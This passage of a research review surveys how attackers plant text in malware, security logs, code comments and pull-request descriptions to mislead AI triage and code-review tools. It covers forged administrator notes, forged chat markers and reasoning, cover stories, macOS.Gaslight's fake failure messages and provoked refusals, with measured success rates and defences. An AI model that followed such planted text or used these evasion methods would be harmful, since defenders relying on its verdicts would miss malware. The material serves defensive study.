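In December 2025, the security company Koi reported a similar attempt in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, an npm package whose name imitates that of a popular programming tool. On installation, the package collects the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sends them to the attacker. Its code also has an unused variable containing a sentence meant for the reader. The sentence starts with an override, an instruction to forget everything the reader knows, followed by a false claim about the evidence, that the code is legitimate and has passed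 tests in an internal sandbox.

Koi says it doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any tool. Koi's own scanner looks for such manipulation and flagged the package for it. The package had almost 17,000 downloads, but a simpler explanation for its survival is that npm left it online even after an open-source security project flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. The vulnerability databases also listed only that version, so developers who installed the later version 1.2.1 got no warning.

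### Posing as someone with authority

A model that receives a note from an administrator can't call the administrator to check it, as a person could. It has only the text and the role label that the surrounding software attaches to it. These labels distinguish parts of the input, such as the operator's system prompt, the user's messages and the output of tools, and developers train the model to give each part a different weight. A note in a log is still part of the log even if it carries an administrator's name, and if the model went by the labels, the name would give the note no extra authority.

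Ye and his co-authors tested whether models rely on the labels. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise which role label surrounds a piece of text. They used ordinary web text, repeated under every label, so the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then took messages that real users had written and labelled them as tool output. Inside the models, text that sounded like a user still looked much like text with a user's label. In four open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B), the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user.

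A bare statement about who is speaking has a similar effect. The team wrote 212 frames for one fixed command, which told an agent to send a secret file to a stranger. Some frames stated that the command came from the user. The researchers hid the framed commands in web pages that the agent had to summarise, made 1,000 attempts, and grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as a user's. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. A higher probe score also predicted more success among the frames that all claimed to be from the user, so the presence of that claim doesn't fully explain the result.

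An attacker can also pose as the model. Reasoning models write notes before they answer, and they have learned to act on the conclusions. In a test with a web page and a secret file, an ordinary fake command worked in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. When researchers added fabricated notes in the style of the target model's reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with forbidden questions, notes with absurd reasons worked nearly as well as notes with plausible ones, 60% against 63%. Success fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers rewrote the notes to keep the argument but remove the model's style.

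None of these experiments involved an AI security tool, but they suggest why a planted note that resembles a finished analysis could be more effective than a command. The model may continue from the forged conclusion as though the conclusion were its own.

### Imitating the markers

Chat software inserts special tokens where each message begins and ends. An attacker can type the same characters, but the software converts them into ordinary tokens. In principle, a model could always identify where a message came from using the special tokens alone.

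Edelman and colleagues think models don't learn this rule because training rarely requires it. In ordinary training conversations, a user's message has genuine markers around it and also sounds like a user. A model can identify the speaker from the style, from anything that resembles a marker, or from the genuine markers, and it will nearly always be right, because these cues point to different speakers only when someone forges one of them.

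Forged markers make planted commands much more effective. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested commands wrapped in imitation chat markers on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks for AI agents. Across six open-weight models, the average success rate rose from 5.18% for plain commands to 32.05% with forged markers. An imitation of one model's markers often worked on another model, especially if the two formats were similar, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model will read the text.

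Edelman and colleagues found the weakness in much newer models. They compared how often each model carried out AgentDojo's malicious tasks when the real user asked and when the request appeared between forged markers in a tool's output. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the real requests and 29.7% of the forged ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 49.8% and 47.8%. Both models refused many requests because the tasks were harmful, but they refused forged requests about as often as real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did better, following forged requests about two-thirds as often as real ones. With harmless tasks, which gave the models no reason to refuse, the attack worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

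These experiments gave the attacker one advantage by allowing any characters in the planted text, whereas some software removes or alters characters that could imitate a marker.

The team also tested the two cues separately by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. Forged markers around neutral text often fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style almost never did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading style. When the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist one kind of forgery, it gained little or no resistance to the other. A model that reliably ignores well-known overrides may therefore still accept a forged boundary.

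The developer of an AI security tool usually adds further markers, such as a pair of tags around each log field. These markers are ordinary text, so the model has no special token to distinguish real ones from imitations.

### The fabricated failures in macOS.Gaslight

macOS.Gaslight combines a forged boundary with forged authority. It is a program for Apple computers that steals browser data and saved passwords and lets its operator run commands. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the research group of the security company SentinelOne, describes a sample that someone uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. The researchers link it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea.

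The program contains a 3.5-kilobyte block with 38 fabricated system messages. The formatting around them imitates the way a triage tool might separate a sample's contents from its own prompt. The messages include reports of an expired access token, a full disk, a process stopped for lack of memory and repeated failed operations, as well as warnings of injection vulnerabilities. According to SentinelLABS, the aim is to make the model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. The messages can do this without persuading the model that the program is harmless.

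Real tools run out of memory and lose access, and a well-designed agent should stop when that happens. The forgery exploits this behaviour. A program outside the model could check most of the claims by measuring the remaining disk space and testing whether the token still works.

SentinelLABS established what the block contains and what it seems designed to do, but reports no test of it on any model. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, under the entry *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), describes the malware as causing triage agents to misinterpret or abort their analysis, which presents the attacker's aim as an outcome. VirusTotal's conventional engines still failed to detect the file a month after the upload, but that isn't evidence that the block works, because messages to a language model have no obvious effect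 on an engine that searches for known patterns.

### The log study

Pandey and Bhujang tested whether such text works on GPT-4o mini by planting it in security logs and counting the results. They assumed an attacker who has no login and no access to the logging system but can send traffic to public servers. The attacker knows that a model will read the records but doesn't know its exact prompt.

Their program generated log entries for six kinds of malicious activity, including attempts to inject database commands, guess passwords and smuggle data out through network lookups. Each test condition had 200 entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The program added planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry, among those an attacker could fill in, and left the harmless ones alone. The planted text used one of four strategies:

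- an override that told the model to ignore its instructions and label the entry benign;
- forged authority, such as a note from a security administrator who had approved the entry;
- a forged boundary, which imitated the end of the log and added a finished benign judgment;
- an override with a prefix that made it look like encoded data, although the text itself was readable.

The model's task was to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack on the labels succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on the summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted judgment, left out the attack or played it down. For recommendations, the attacker wanted the model to advise doing nothing or not escalating.

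The study compared an undefended prompt with three simple defences. The first marked each field with tags, and the system prompt described the fields' contents as untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder. The third kept the tags but, instead of filtering, limited the model's output to one of three labels or one of a few prewritten sentences. Testing four strategies on three tasks with four versions of the prompt gave 48 conditions. The table leaves out the disguised override, which failed in all 12 of its conditions.

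| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and phrase filter | Marked fields and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| | Forged boundary | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| | Forged boundary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
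| Recommendation | Override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| | Forged boundary | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Overrides, whether plain or disguised, never led the model to label a malicious entry benign. Forged authority did so for 68% of the malicious entries when the prompt had no defence, or about 82 of 120. Since the model evidently could recognise the attacks in these entries when the planted text was an override, the forged notes, rather than ordinary mistakes, must account for nearly all of the 68%. However, an obvious override may itself look malicious and make the model more suspicious than an untouched entry would.

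Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. In one example, the log contained an obvious attempt to inject database commands, followed by a forged end of the log and a judgment that the activity was benign. The model described the entry as routine application traffic. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a summary requires more decisions than a label, because the model must choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt.

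Success was also defined more broadly for summaries, where it included playing the attack down. A comparable labelling error is calling a malicious entry merely suspicious, which happened in fewer than 8% of cases in every labelling condition. Counting those cases as successes would not bring the forged boundary's 17% success rate close to 96%.

### What the defences achieved

The average success rate across all strategies and tasks fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages weight every strategy equally, including the disguised override that never worked, but an attacker has no reason to spread attempts evenly over good and bad strategies.

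If the attacker uses the most successful strategy for each task, the average success rate over the three tasks is about 68% without a defence, 43% with marked fields, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed outputs. The difference between the filter and fixed outputs is too small to show which is better, but fixed outputs no longer appear to be ahead. Even with the filter, the best available text still worked on about a quarter of malicious entries, although the attacker had never seen the prompt.

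Marking the fields helped much more against some attacks than others. Together with the warning about untrusted data, it cut the success rate of forged authority on labels from 68% to 15%. Against forged boundaries, it had no measurable effect on labels and still left 75% of summaries corrupted. This is plausible, since the attack imitates the kind of markers that the defence uses. The phrase filter did better against this attack, presumably because it recognised phrases in the planted judgments. An attacker might get past it with other phrases, but the study did not test adaptive attacks.

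The published results also leave out how the defences affected the 80 harmless entries, so some of the improvement may have come from treating all entries as more suspicious.

### Why fixed labels didn't stop forged authority

The least expected result concerns forged authority and labels. With marked fields alone, the attack succeeded on 15% of malicious entries. With marked fields and a fixed set of labels, it succeeded on 33%. If the entries are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

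$$0.33 - 0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{120} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{120}} \approx 0.18 \pm 0.11.$$

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the real uncertainty is larger, because a program generated the entries from a limited number of templates, and entries from the same template may succeed or fail together.

The fixed labels failed to help because they restrict only what the tool can output, and the model has already read the forged note when it picks a label. The attacker wants "benign", which is one of the permitted labels. A format check prevents stray text and invented categories, and would have rejected the reply that Skynet was written to elicit, but it can't distinguish a correct "benign" from a false one.

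The same problem affects models built to choose from a list. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads customers' emails and selects either approval or manual review. The company's policy allows automatic refunds of up to $5. A customer who wants $200 can add an instruction to skip the checks, and the attack succeeds if the model then scores "approve" above manual review. The output is still one of the two permitted options and contains no suspicious text.

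The reason the labels made matters worse is less certain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice leaves the model less room, so its deference to the forged administrator tips more decisions towards benign. They didn't test this explanation, and they describe the choice as binary although the tool offered three labels. Another possibility is that some unrestricted answers mentioned both the attack and the supposed approval. Such an answer wouldn't count as a benign verdict, but it might become one when converted to a single label. Comparing the model's original answers with the final labels would help decide between these explanations.

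Fixed outputs did help on summaries, where they cut the success rate of forged boundaries from 75% with marked fields to 38%, and that of forged authority from 44% to 24%. A free-text summary can omit or soften an attack in many ways, and limiting the summary to a few prepared sentences removes most of them.

### A simulated analyst built from older results

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that imitates a model's responses, so that others could test their software without paying for a real model. The program turns the details of each case into a number and uses that number to determine whether the attack succeeds, at rates taken from earlier research on prompt injection. It doesn't interpret the logs, and the same case always gives the same result.

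The program predicted that overrides would suppress 92% of malicious labels without a defence, but they suppressed none. It used success rates from a period when overrides were among the strongest attacks, and developers have since trained models against them. For forged boundaries in undefended summaries, it predicted a 95% success rate, close to the observed 96%, but it underestimated how well they would work once defences were in place. Fixed success rates can't easily capture how an attack interacts with a particular task and defence.

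Predicted success rates differed from observed rates by an average (mean absolute error) of 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. Because most observed rates were low, predicting a success rate of zero for every attack would have produced smaller average errors, of about 13, 26 and 13 points. The simulation was therefore a less accurate guide to this model's security than assuming it had no weakness, though that assumption would also have been badly wrong.

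A security team could make a similar error by testing its tool only with well-known override commands. GPT-4o mini would score perfectly on labels in such a test, but it would still accept most forged notes that claim to be from an administrator.

### Results on newer models

The log study tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that was weak at security analysis even without planted text. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes an alert triage test in which it judged 75 of 100 alerts correctly, compared with 98 for GPT-5 and 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of its errors were false alarms, so the test doesn't show that a forged note would mislead it more easily than the other models. But the log study's rates can't serve as estimates for the models that security teams use now.

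The closest newer test is in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). Canale simulated the logs of a large technology company and gave a model the alerts that earlier detection stages had raised. The prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data, and an alert was closed if the model judged it benign with enough confidence. Canale then added fixed strings to fields an attacker could write, including an order to classify the event as benign, the familiar command to ignore previous instructions, and a fake tool call. Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed one attack case because of the added text, and Gemini 4 closed none.

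Canale compared the same cases with and without the planted text, because the models made many mistakes even without it. In a run without planted text, flash-lite's verdicts left 17 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert, and Gemini 4's left 12. Counting only the alerts closed after text was planted would have wrongly attributed many of these mistakes to the attacker.

The near-total failure of these strings doesn't necessarily contradict the success of forged boundaries in the tests by Edelman and colleagues, because the two attacks were quite different. Edelman and colleagues forged complete user requests, in whatever format they liked, and gave them to agents whose job was to carry out users' requests. Canale added short strings to log fields for a model that had to judge the surrounding events. Nobody has yet shown whether the more elaborate forgery would work on a current log analysis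 tool, and the result with Gemini 4 isn't strong enough to rule it out.

Canale's attacker did better when another model rewrote the text after each failed attempt. One text that worked described a debugging program as "authorized by the SRE team", the engineers who keep the company's services running. None of the successful texts gave orders, but an appeal to authority could still influence the newer models when it was part of an ordinary explanation for what the log showed.

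## Cover stories that explain away real evidence

A cover story adds a false fact to the evidence but contains no instructions, so a model can do exactly what its operator asked and still reach the wrong verdict.

Spyware records keystrokes, captures the screen and restarts whenever the computer boots (persistence). Endpoint detection and response (EDR) agents, which companies install on their own computers to watch for intruders, do the same. These functions alone don't distinguish the two, so an analyst looks for signs of who made the program. A malware author can fake those signs by writing a known vendor's name into the file, and can describe the keystroke recording as part of a self-test.

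Bayes' rule gives the weight that such a claim deserves. Write $e$ for the suspicious functions and $c$ for the claim. The odds that the program is malware rather than a security product are

$$\frac{P(\text{malware}\mid e,c)}{P(\text{product}\mid e,c)}=\frac{P(\text{malware})}{P(\text{product})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{malware})}{P(e\mid\text{product})}\times\frac{P(c\mid e,\text{malware})}{P(c\mid e,\text{product})}.$$

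If both kinds of program use the same functions, the second ratio on the right is close to 1, and the claim can decide the verdict. But anyone can type a vendor's name into a file. If malware authors make the claim as often as vendors do, the last ratio is also close to 1, and the claim should have no effect. A model that treats the claim as ordinary product information sets this ratio far too low. A valid digital signature deserves more weight because a malware author can't simply type one.

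### False reasons get past training against orders

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in its evidence without making it more sceptical of the evidence itself. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, measured the difference on the tasks of recognising spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews. To each item they added either a conventional override instruction or a false rule for the task, with a short argument applying the rule to the item. For a spam email, the false rule could be that all spam supposedly has a certain feature, which this email lacks.

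The team tried both attacks on models hardened with two training methods. StruQ teaches a model to take instructions only from a separate, marked channel. SecAlign teaches it to prefer answers that follow the operator over answers that follow planted commands. The table gives the share of originally correct labels that changed. The override used here combines several techniques.

| Task | Planted text | StruQ | SecAlign |
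|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Override | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| | False rule | 58.9% | 55.3% |
| Toxic comments | Override | 18.1% | 2.1% |
| | False rule | 47.3% | 15.2% |
| Film reviews | Override | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| | False rule | 56.1% | 22.8% |

SecAlign training reduced the effect of false rules on two of the tasks. False rules weren't always the most successful attack. A much longer text that gradually changed the subject before giving its command altered 84.8% of spam labels under SecAlign.

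Liu and colleagues also tested whether the deceived model was still doing its job. They added small instructions to the operator's prompt, such as a request to answer in JSON, and gave the spam task to Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model followed the JSON instruction at most 49% of the time under the various overrides, but 98% of the time with a false rule. A monitor that checks whether a model has abandoned its task would therefore detect many overrides but few false rules.

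These results come from fairly small open models. Half of the emails were harmless, so the spam rates also include harmless emails that the model came to label as spam, which doesn't help a spammer. A false rule also still tells the model how to do its task, so it is more like an order than a cover story is. Choi and colleagues tested actual cover stories, on malware.

### A false identity for malware

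Choi and colleagues started with 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, and kept the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro called malicious in their original form. They then added a small block of text to a part of each file that never runs. The text falsely identified the program as a real security product and gave innocent reasons for the kinds of behaviour that analysts find suspicious, and the file's metadata matched this story. The program's own code and its list of operating-system functions stayed the same, so the model still received all the original evidence.

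In this test, the cover story changed 30 of Gemini's verdicts to benign, while plain override text changed none. The team queried each file only once and chose the text in advance instead of adjusting it after failures.

The content of the story made a large difference. In a comparison without the matching metadata, the researchers tried three stories on Gemini:

| Claimed identity | Verdict became benign | Verdict fell at all |
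|---|---|---|
| Academic sample | 14 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Authorised penetration test | 18 of 35 | 21 of 35 |
| Self-test of an EDR agent | 29 of 35 | 30 of 35 |

The academic story asserts good intentions but gives no reason for a program to record keystrokes. It often made Gemini's verdict less certain without changing it to benign. The penetration-test story presents the behaviour as authorised, because a penetration test is a simulated attack that a company orders against itself. The EDR story gives each suspicious function a normal purpose, and nearly every verdict it moved went all the way to benign. This supports the idea that a cover story works by resolving an ambiguity, and that merely asserting innocence is much less effective.

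Adding the matching metadata raised the count only from 29 to 30, and the team got 29 again when it later repeated the full attack.

### Measuring partial success

Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, never called an attacked file benign. To capture smaller effects, Choi and colleagues arranged the verdicts in four tiers: benign (0), unknown (1), suspicious (2) and malicious (3). "Unknown" ranks below "suspicious" because an abstention usually prompts less action from analysts. Strict success is a fall to tier 0, and soft success is any fall from tier 3. The mean tier shift also takes account of how far each verdict fell. If $t_i$ is the tier of file $i$ under attack and all $N$ files started as malicious, it is

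$$\text{mean tier shift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3-t_i).$$

For Gemini, 30 verdicts fell by three tiers and one fell by one tier, so the shift is

$$\frac{30\times 3+1\times 1}{35}=\frac{91}{35}=2.6.$$

The same arithmetic, run backwards from the published rates, gives the number of verdicts of each kind for all three models.

| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious | Soft success | Mean tier shift |
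|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 88.6% | 2.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 | 71.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 42.9% | 0.43 |

The mean tier shift can mislead because it treats every step as equally serious. A tool that rates all 35 files suspicious has a shift of 1.0. A tool that rates ten of them benign and the rest malicious has a shift of only 0.86, although it lets ten malicious programs through. An operator who cares mainly about missed malware should look at the strict rate first.

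The soft rates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude may also include files that these models never called malicious, since Gemini's verdicts determined which files were used. A separate comparison in the paper includes nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro called suspicious both with and without the cover story. If all nine are among the 35, the attack can account for at most 16 of the model's 25 apparent falls.

That comparison measured whether the model's stated confidence changed on files whose verdict stayed the same. On files each model still called malicious, GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a 0-to-1 scale, and Claude's fell by 0.019. Both drops are statistically significant, but Claude's is too small to matter much in practice unless an operator sorts files by confidence.

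When Claude kept its verdict, it often cited the cover story as evidence against the file. It wrote that real products rarely contain text excusing their behaviour to people who take them apart, and it compared the program's functions with those expected of the named product. In small pilot tests, the model also labelled the file an impostor when the story contradicted other facts about it, so a clumsy cover story can make detection easier.

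### A weaker result on Linux malware

The researchers repeated the test with 40 malicious Linux programs and a cover story about a Linux security agent. Gemini called 16 of them (40%) benign, and its mean tier shift was 1.25. GPT-5.5 Pro called all but one of the files malicious, and Claude called all but three malicious. Neither model called any file benign.

Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the cover story fit. The Windows samples behaved much like an EDR agent. The Linux samples looked more like botnet software for routers and cameras, which a company's security agent has little reason to resemble. They were written for processors common in those devices and could download more files over a simple, old protocol.

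This explanation fits the comparison of the three stories on Windows, but the Linux test doesn't establish it. The Linux samples may have been more obviously malicious, which would also explain why GPT-5.5 Pro recognised 39 of 40 despite the story. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same Linux files with a story that suits them better. The Linux rates are also calculated from all 40 files, while the Windows rates include only files that Gemini had first called malicious.

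### Telling the model to doubt the story

The same study tested a defensive prompt on Gemini and the 35 Windows files. The prompt said that the attacker controlled the file's strings, section names and metadata, and told the model to treat a program's statements about itself as claims that need verification, but it didn't mention cover stories. Benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15, and all non-malicious verdicts, including benign ones, fell from 31 to 22.

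All 14 files whose outcome changed from benign did so in the defence's favour. If the prompt had no effect, each such change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of a result this lopsided would be

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14}\approx 0.0001.$$

The prompt helped, but the model still judged 15 of 35 malicious programs benign after reading a warning about claims like these. One likely reason is that it had no way to check them. It was told to verify the claim about a vendor, but the extract had no field showing whether the file had a valid signature from that vendor. Choi and colleagues recommend that an ordinary program check such claims and pass the result to the model, though they didn't build or test this.

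The prompt's effect on harmless software is also unknown, because the study included none. Genuine security products also use suspicious functions and describe themselves in their own files. A tool that discounts all such descriptions might catch malware that uses the cover story but wrongly flag real EDR agents as suspicious.

### Code comments: documentation or bait

If a malicious Windows file falsely carries a security product's name, a signature check might expose the lie. Claims in source code comments are harder to check because programmers write comments to tell reviewers things that the code doesn't show. A comment may say that another part of the system has already checked an input, or that a value can never be empty. A true comment of this kind can show that code that looks vulnerable is safe, so an attacker can use a false one as a cover story. The model often sees only part of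 the project and can't tell whether the comment is true.

Code review tools differ in how much they trust comments in the code. According to Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, OpenAI's Codex Security drops a finding only when the source code itself provides contrary evidence, so a comment that merely says "safe" doesn't count. Capital One's VulnHunter includes a step for doubting comments. A set of review instructions from Trail of Bits gives comments more weight. Rust programmers conventionally mark risky operations with a comment explaining why they are safe, and these instructions treat such a comment as a reason to lower a finding's severity if the model decides that the explanation holds. This respects a useful convention, but the explanation comes from the author of the code, so an attacker could write a false one.

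Evron also planted a safety comment next to a real vulnerability and ran RepoAudit, an open-source auditing tool, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one of three runs, the tool dropped the finding, leaving the vulnerability out of its report. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that a current model can be fooled this way.

### A large test that found almost no effect

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short pieces of code in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. Each piece had several versions that differed only in their comments. Some versions had no comments, some had accurate or neutral ones, and some had comments meant to hide the vulnerability, for example by citing an invented security review. A model passed if its answer contained at least one keyword for the vulnerability.

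The table compares code without comments to code with the main set of deceptive comments. "Lost" counts flaws the model found only without the comments, and "gained" counts those it found only with them. Missing answers reduced the sample to 99 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 75 for Sonar Pro.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with deceptive comments | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
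| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

No difference is statistically significant; the smallest p-value is 0.219. Thornton says the comments caused the five commercial models to miss 14 flaws they had caught without them. But the same models also caught 13 flaws with the comments that they had missed without them, so most of the 14 misses probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. A real effect is more likely for one sample, a complicated Java authorisation check, because three models missed its flaw with the same comment.

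The result is stronger for some models than for others. Thornton estimated that the test would almost certainly notice a drop of ten percentage points, but assumed that hardly any flaws would change in the opposite direction. That is roughly true of Claude Opus 4.6 and false for the open models. For Llama 3.3, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share of flaws lost is

$$\frac{12-11}{100}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{12+11}}{100}\approx 0.01\pm 0.09,$$

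so a loss of up to about ten points remains possible.

More elaborate comments, with named reviewers or real references to security standards, did no better. Thornton tried these on only 30 samples, which were easier than average. That explains most of why the comments seemed to help the models find flaws.

This null result doesn't necessarily contradict the malware study, because the tasks differ. Most of Thornton's samples were 15 to 60 lines long, with the flaw in plain view. When a database query visibly includes unfiltered input, a comment about a past review doesn't change what the code does. A keyboard hook, by contrast, is consistent with a harmless program. Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance and didn't respond to the model's reasoning.

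### Notices in real malicious scripts

Attackers put such claims in real code. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts that customers ran on the company's network in March 2026 to hide and redirect internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of comments in several languages, addressed to AI code reviewers. The comments described the script as a legitimate, harmless private project but did not give the model any commands.

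Cloudflare then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and tested seven unnamed models on them. With 20 notices per script, detection by the three strongest models stayed the same or rose slightly, but one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 notices, the three strongest models all flagged more scripts than before, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious.

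The company also reports that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Average detection in those cases was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. The difference is probably due more to file size than to the notices. A fixed number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and even without notices the models found the malicious part in only 17.6% of scripts over three megabytes. Adding 20 notices lowered detection by about five points among those large scripts but raised it by about five among scripts under 100 kilobytes. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures suggest that these crude notices helped attackers little.

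### Reassurance from outside the code

A reviewer also reads text around the code, such as the author's name, the description of the change and the results of earlier scans. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) held the code fixed and varied only this context for eight models, five open and three proprietary. Each test compared a reassuring context with an alarming one. For example, the prompt attributed the code either to a principal security engineer or to a new junior developer.

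All eight models changed some verdicts. The average difference between the two versions was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier scan result and 18.4% for the author. Some models instead became more suspicious of code with a reassuring author or scan result. Verdicts on flaws that require understanding the program's logic were 1.3 to 2 times as sensitive to context as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. This may be another reason Thornton's short samples were hard to explain away.

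The context mostly changed how readily the models flagged code as vulnerable and hardly affected how well they could tell vulnerable code from safe code. Alarming context increased correct detections and false alarms by nearly the same amount, and models that switched their verdict to "vulnerable" often couldn't identify the actual flaw.

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked six named models about 247 vulnerable files and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. In one version of the test, the operator's prompt firmly stated that the file didn't contain the type of flaw in question.

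| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, reassuring prompt | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt | Fixed files flagged, reassuring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
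| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o mini had almost no ability to find flaws even without reassurance. It flagged nearly every file with the neutral prompt and almost none with the reassuring one, so the drop across the first two columns doesn't mean that reassurance destroyed that ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at telling flawed files from fixed ones when reassured, perhaps because the prompt named the type of flaw to look for. Some alarms on fixed files may also have been correct, since a file can have other flaws.

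This experiment measures sensitivity to reassurance, not an attack, because an attacker doesn't write the operator's prompt. In a second experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether misleading descriptions could get Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, to accept pull requests that put 33 known vulnerabilities back into private copies of real projects. Standard claims of safety failed or made the reviewers more suspicious, but descriptions adapted to the reviewer succeeded in 32 of the 33 cases. Comments inside the code follow a similar pattern. In an unrelated paper also titled *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report that adapted comments misled four detectors built on Qwen and GPT-4o models in more than 90% of cases, while a single fixed comment mostly failed. Thornton's null result therefore applies to attackers who write one comment and don't adapt it to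 the detector.

### Should the model see the comments at all?

In the pull-request experiment, removing the descriptions before review restored detection in every case where they had misled a reviewer. A description sits outside the program, so a tool can judge the change without it. Removing comments from the code is less reliable. When Thornton stripped them, GPT-5.2's detection rate rose from 91.9% to 95.9%, but DeepSeek Chat's fell from 93.0% to 89.0%, the same as its rate on code that never had comments.

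The models missed 14 flaws only when deceptive comments were present. A prompt that told them to treat comments as untrusted reduced that number to 4. Another option is to review the code twice, once with comments and once without, and keep every finding. This found 96.1% of flaws on average across four commercial models. Some of that gain would occur without any deception, since a second attempt catches flaws that the first missed by chance.

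Hints from static analysis, which checks code against fixed rules without running it, raised the average to 96.9% in a single pass. The test favoured these hints, because Thornton had already confirmed that conventional tools could detect every flaw in the set. In an ordinary project, such tools miss some flaws and raise many false alarms. Thornton didn't measure false alarms for any of these defences. This gap matters most for the double review, because a mistaken finding from either pass ends up in the report.

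## Provoked refusals that stop an analysis

In a provoked refusal, an attacker tries to stop a security tool from reporting on malicious code by placing text on a forbidden subject, such as nuclear or biological weapons, beside it. The tool passes both to the model in a single prompt, so the model may refuse a routine request to analyse a file because it resembles a request for something forbidden. The attacker then doesn't have to make the code look harmless, and the attack can work even when the model would have recognised the malware.

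### How a missing answer becomes a pass

A refusal can come from the model, which replies that it can't help, or from a guardrail, usually a small separate classifier that cuts off the reply. A clearer prompt may help when the model treats the file as a request, but may do little about a guardrail that the operator doesn't control.

The program that called the model receives the two kinds of refusal in different forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's block carries a special marker. Input that fails an initial check produces an error code instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the server reports a blocked request as successful, and the reply may be completely empty. A program that only looks for errors will carry on as if it had received an analysis:

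```
reply    = ask_model(package)
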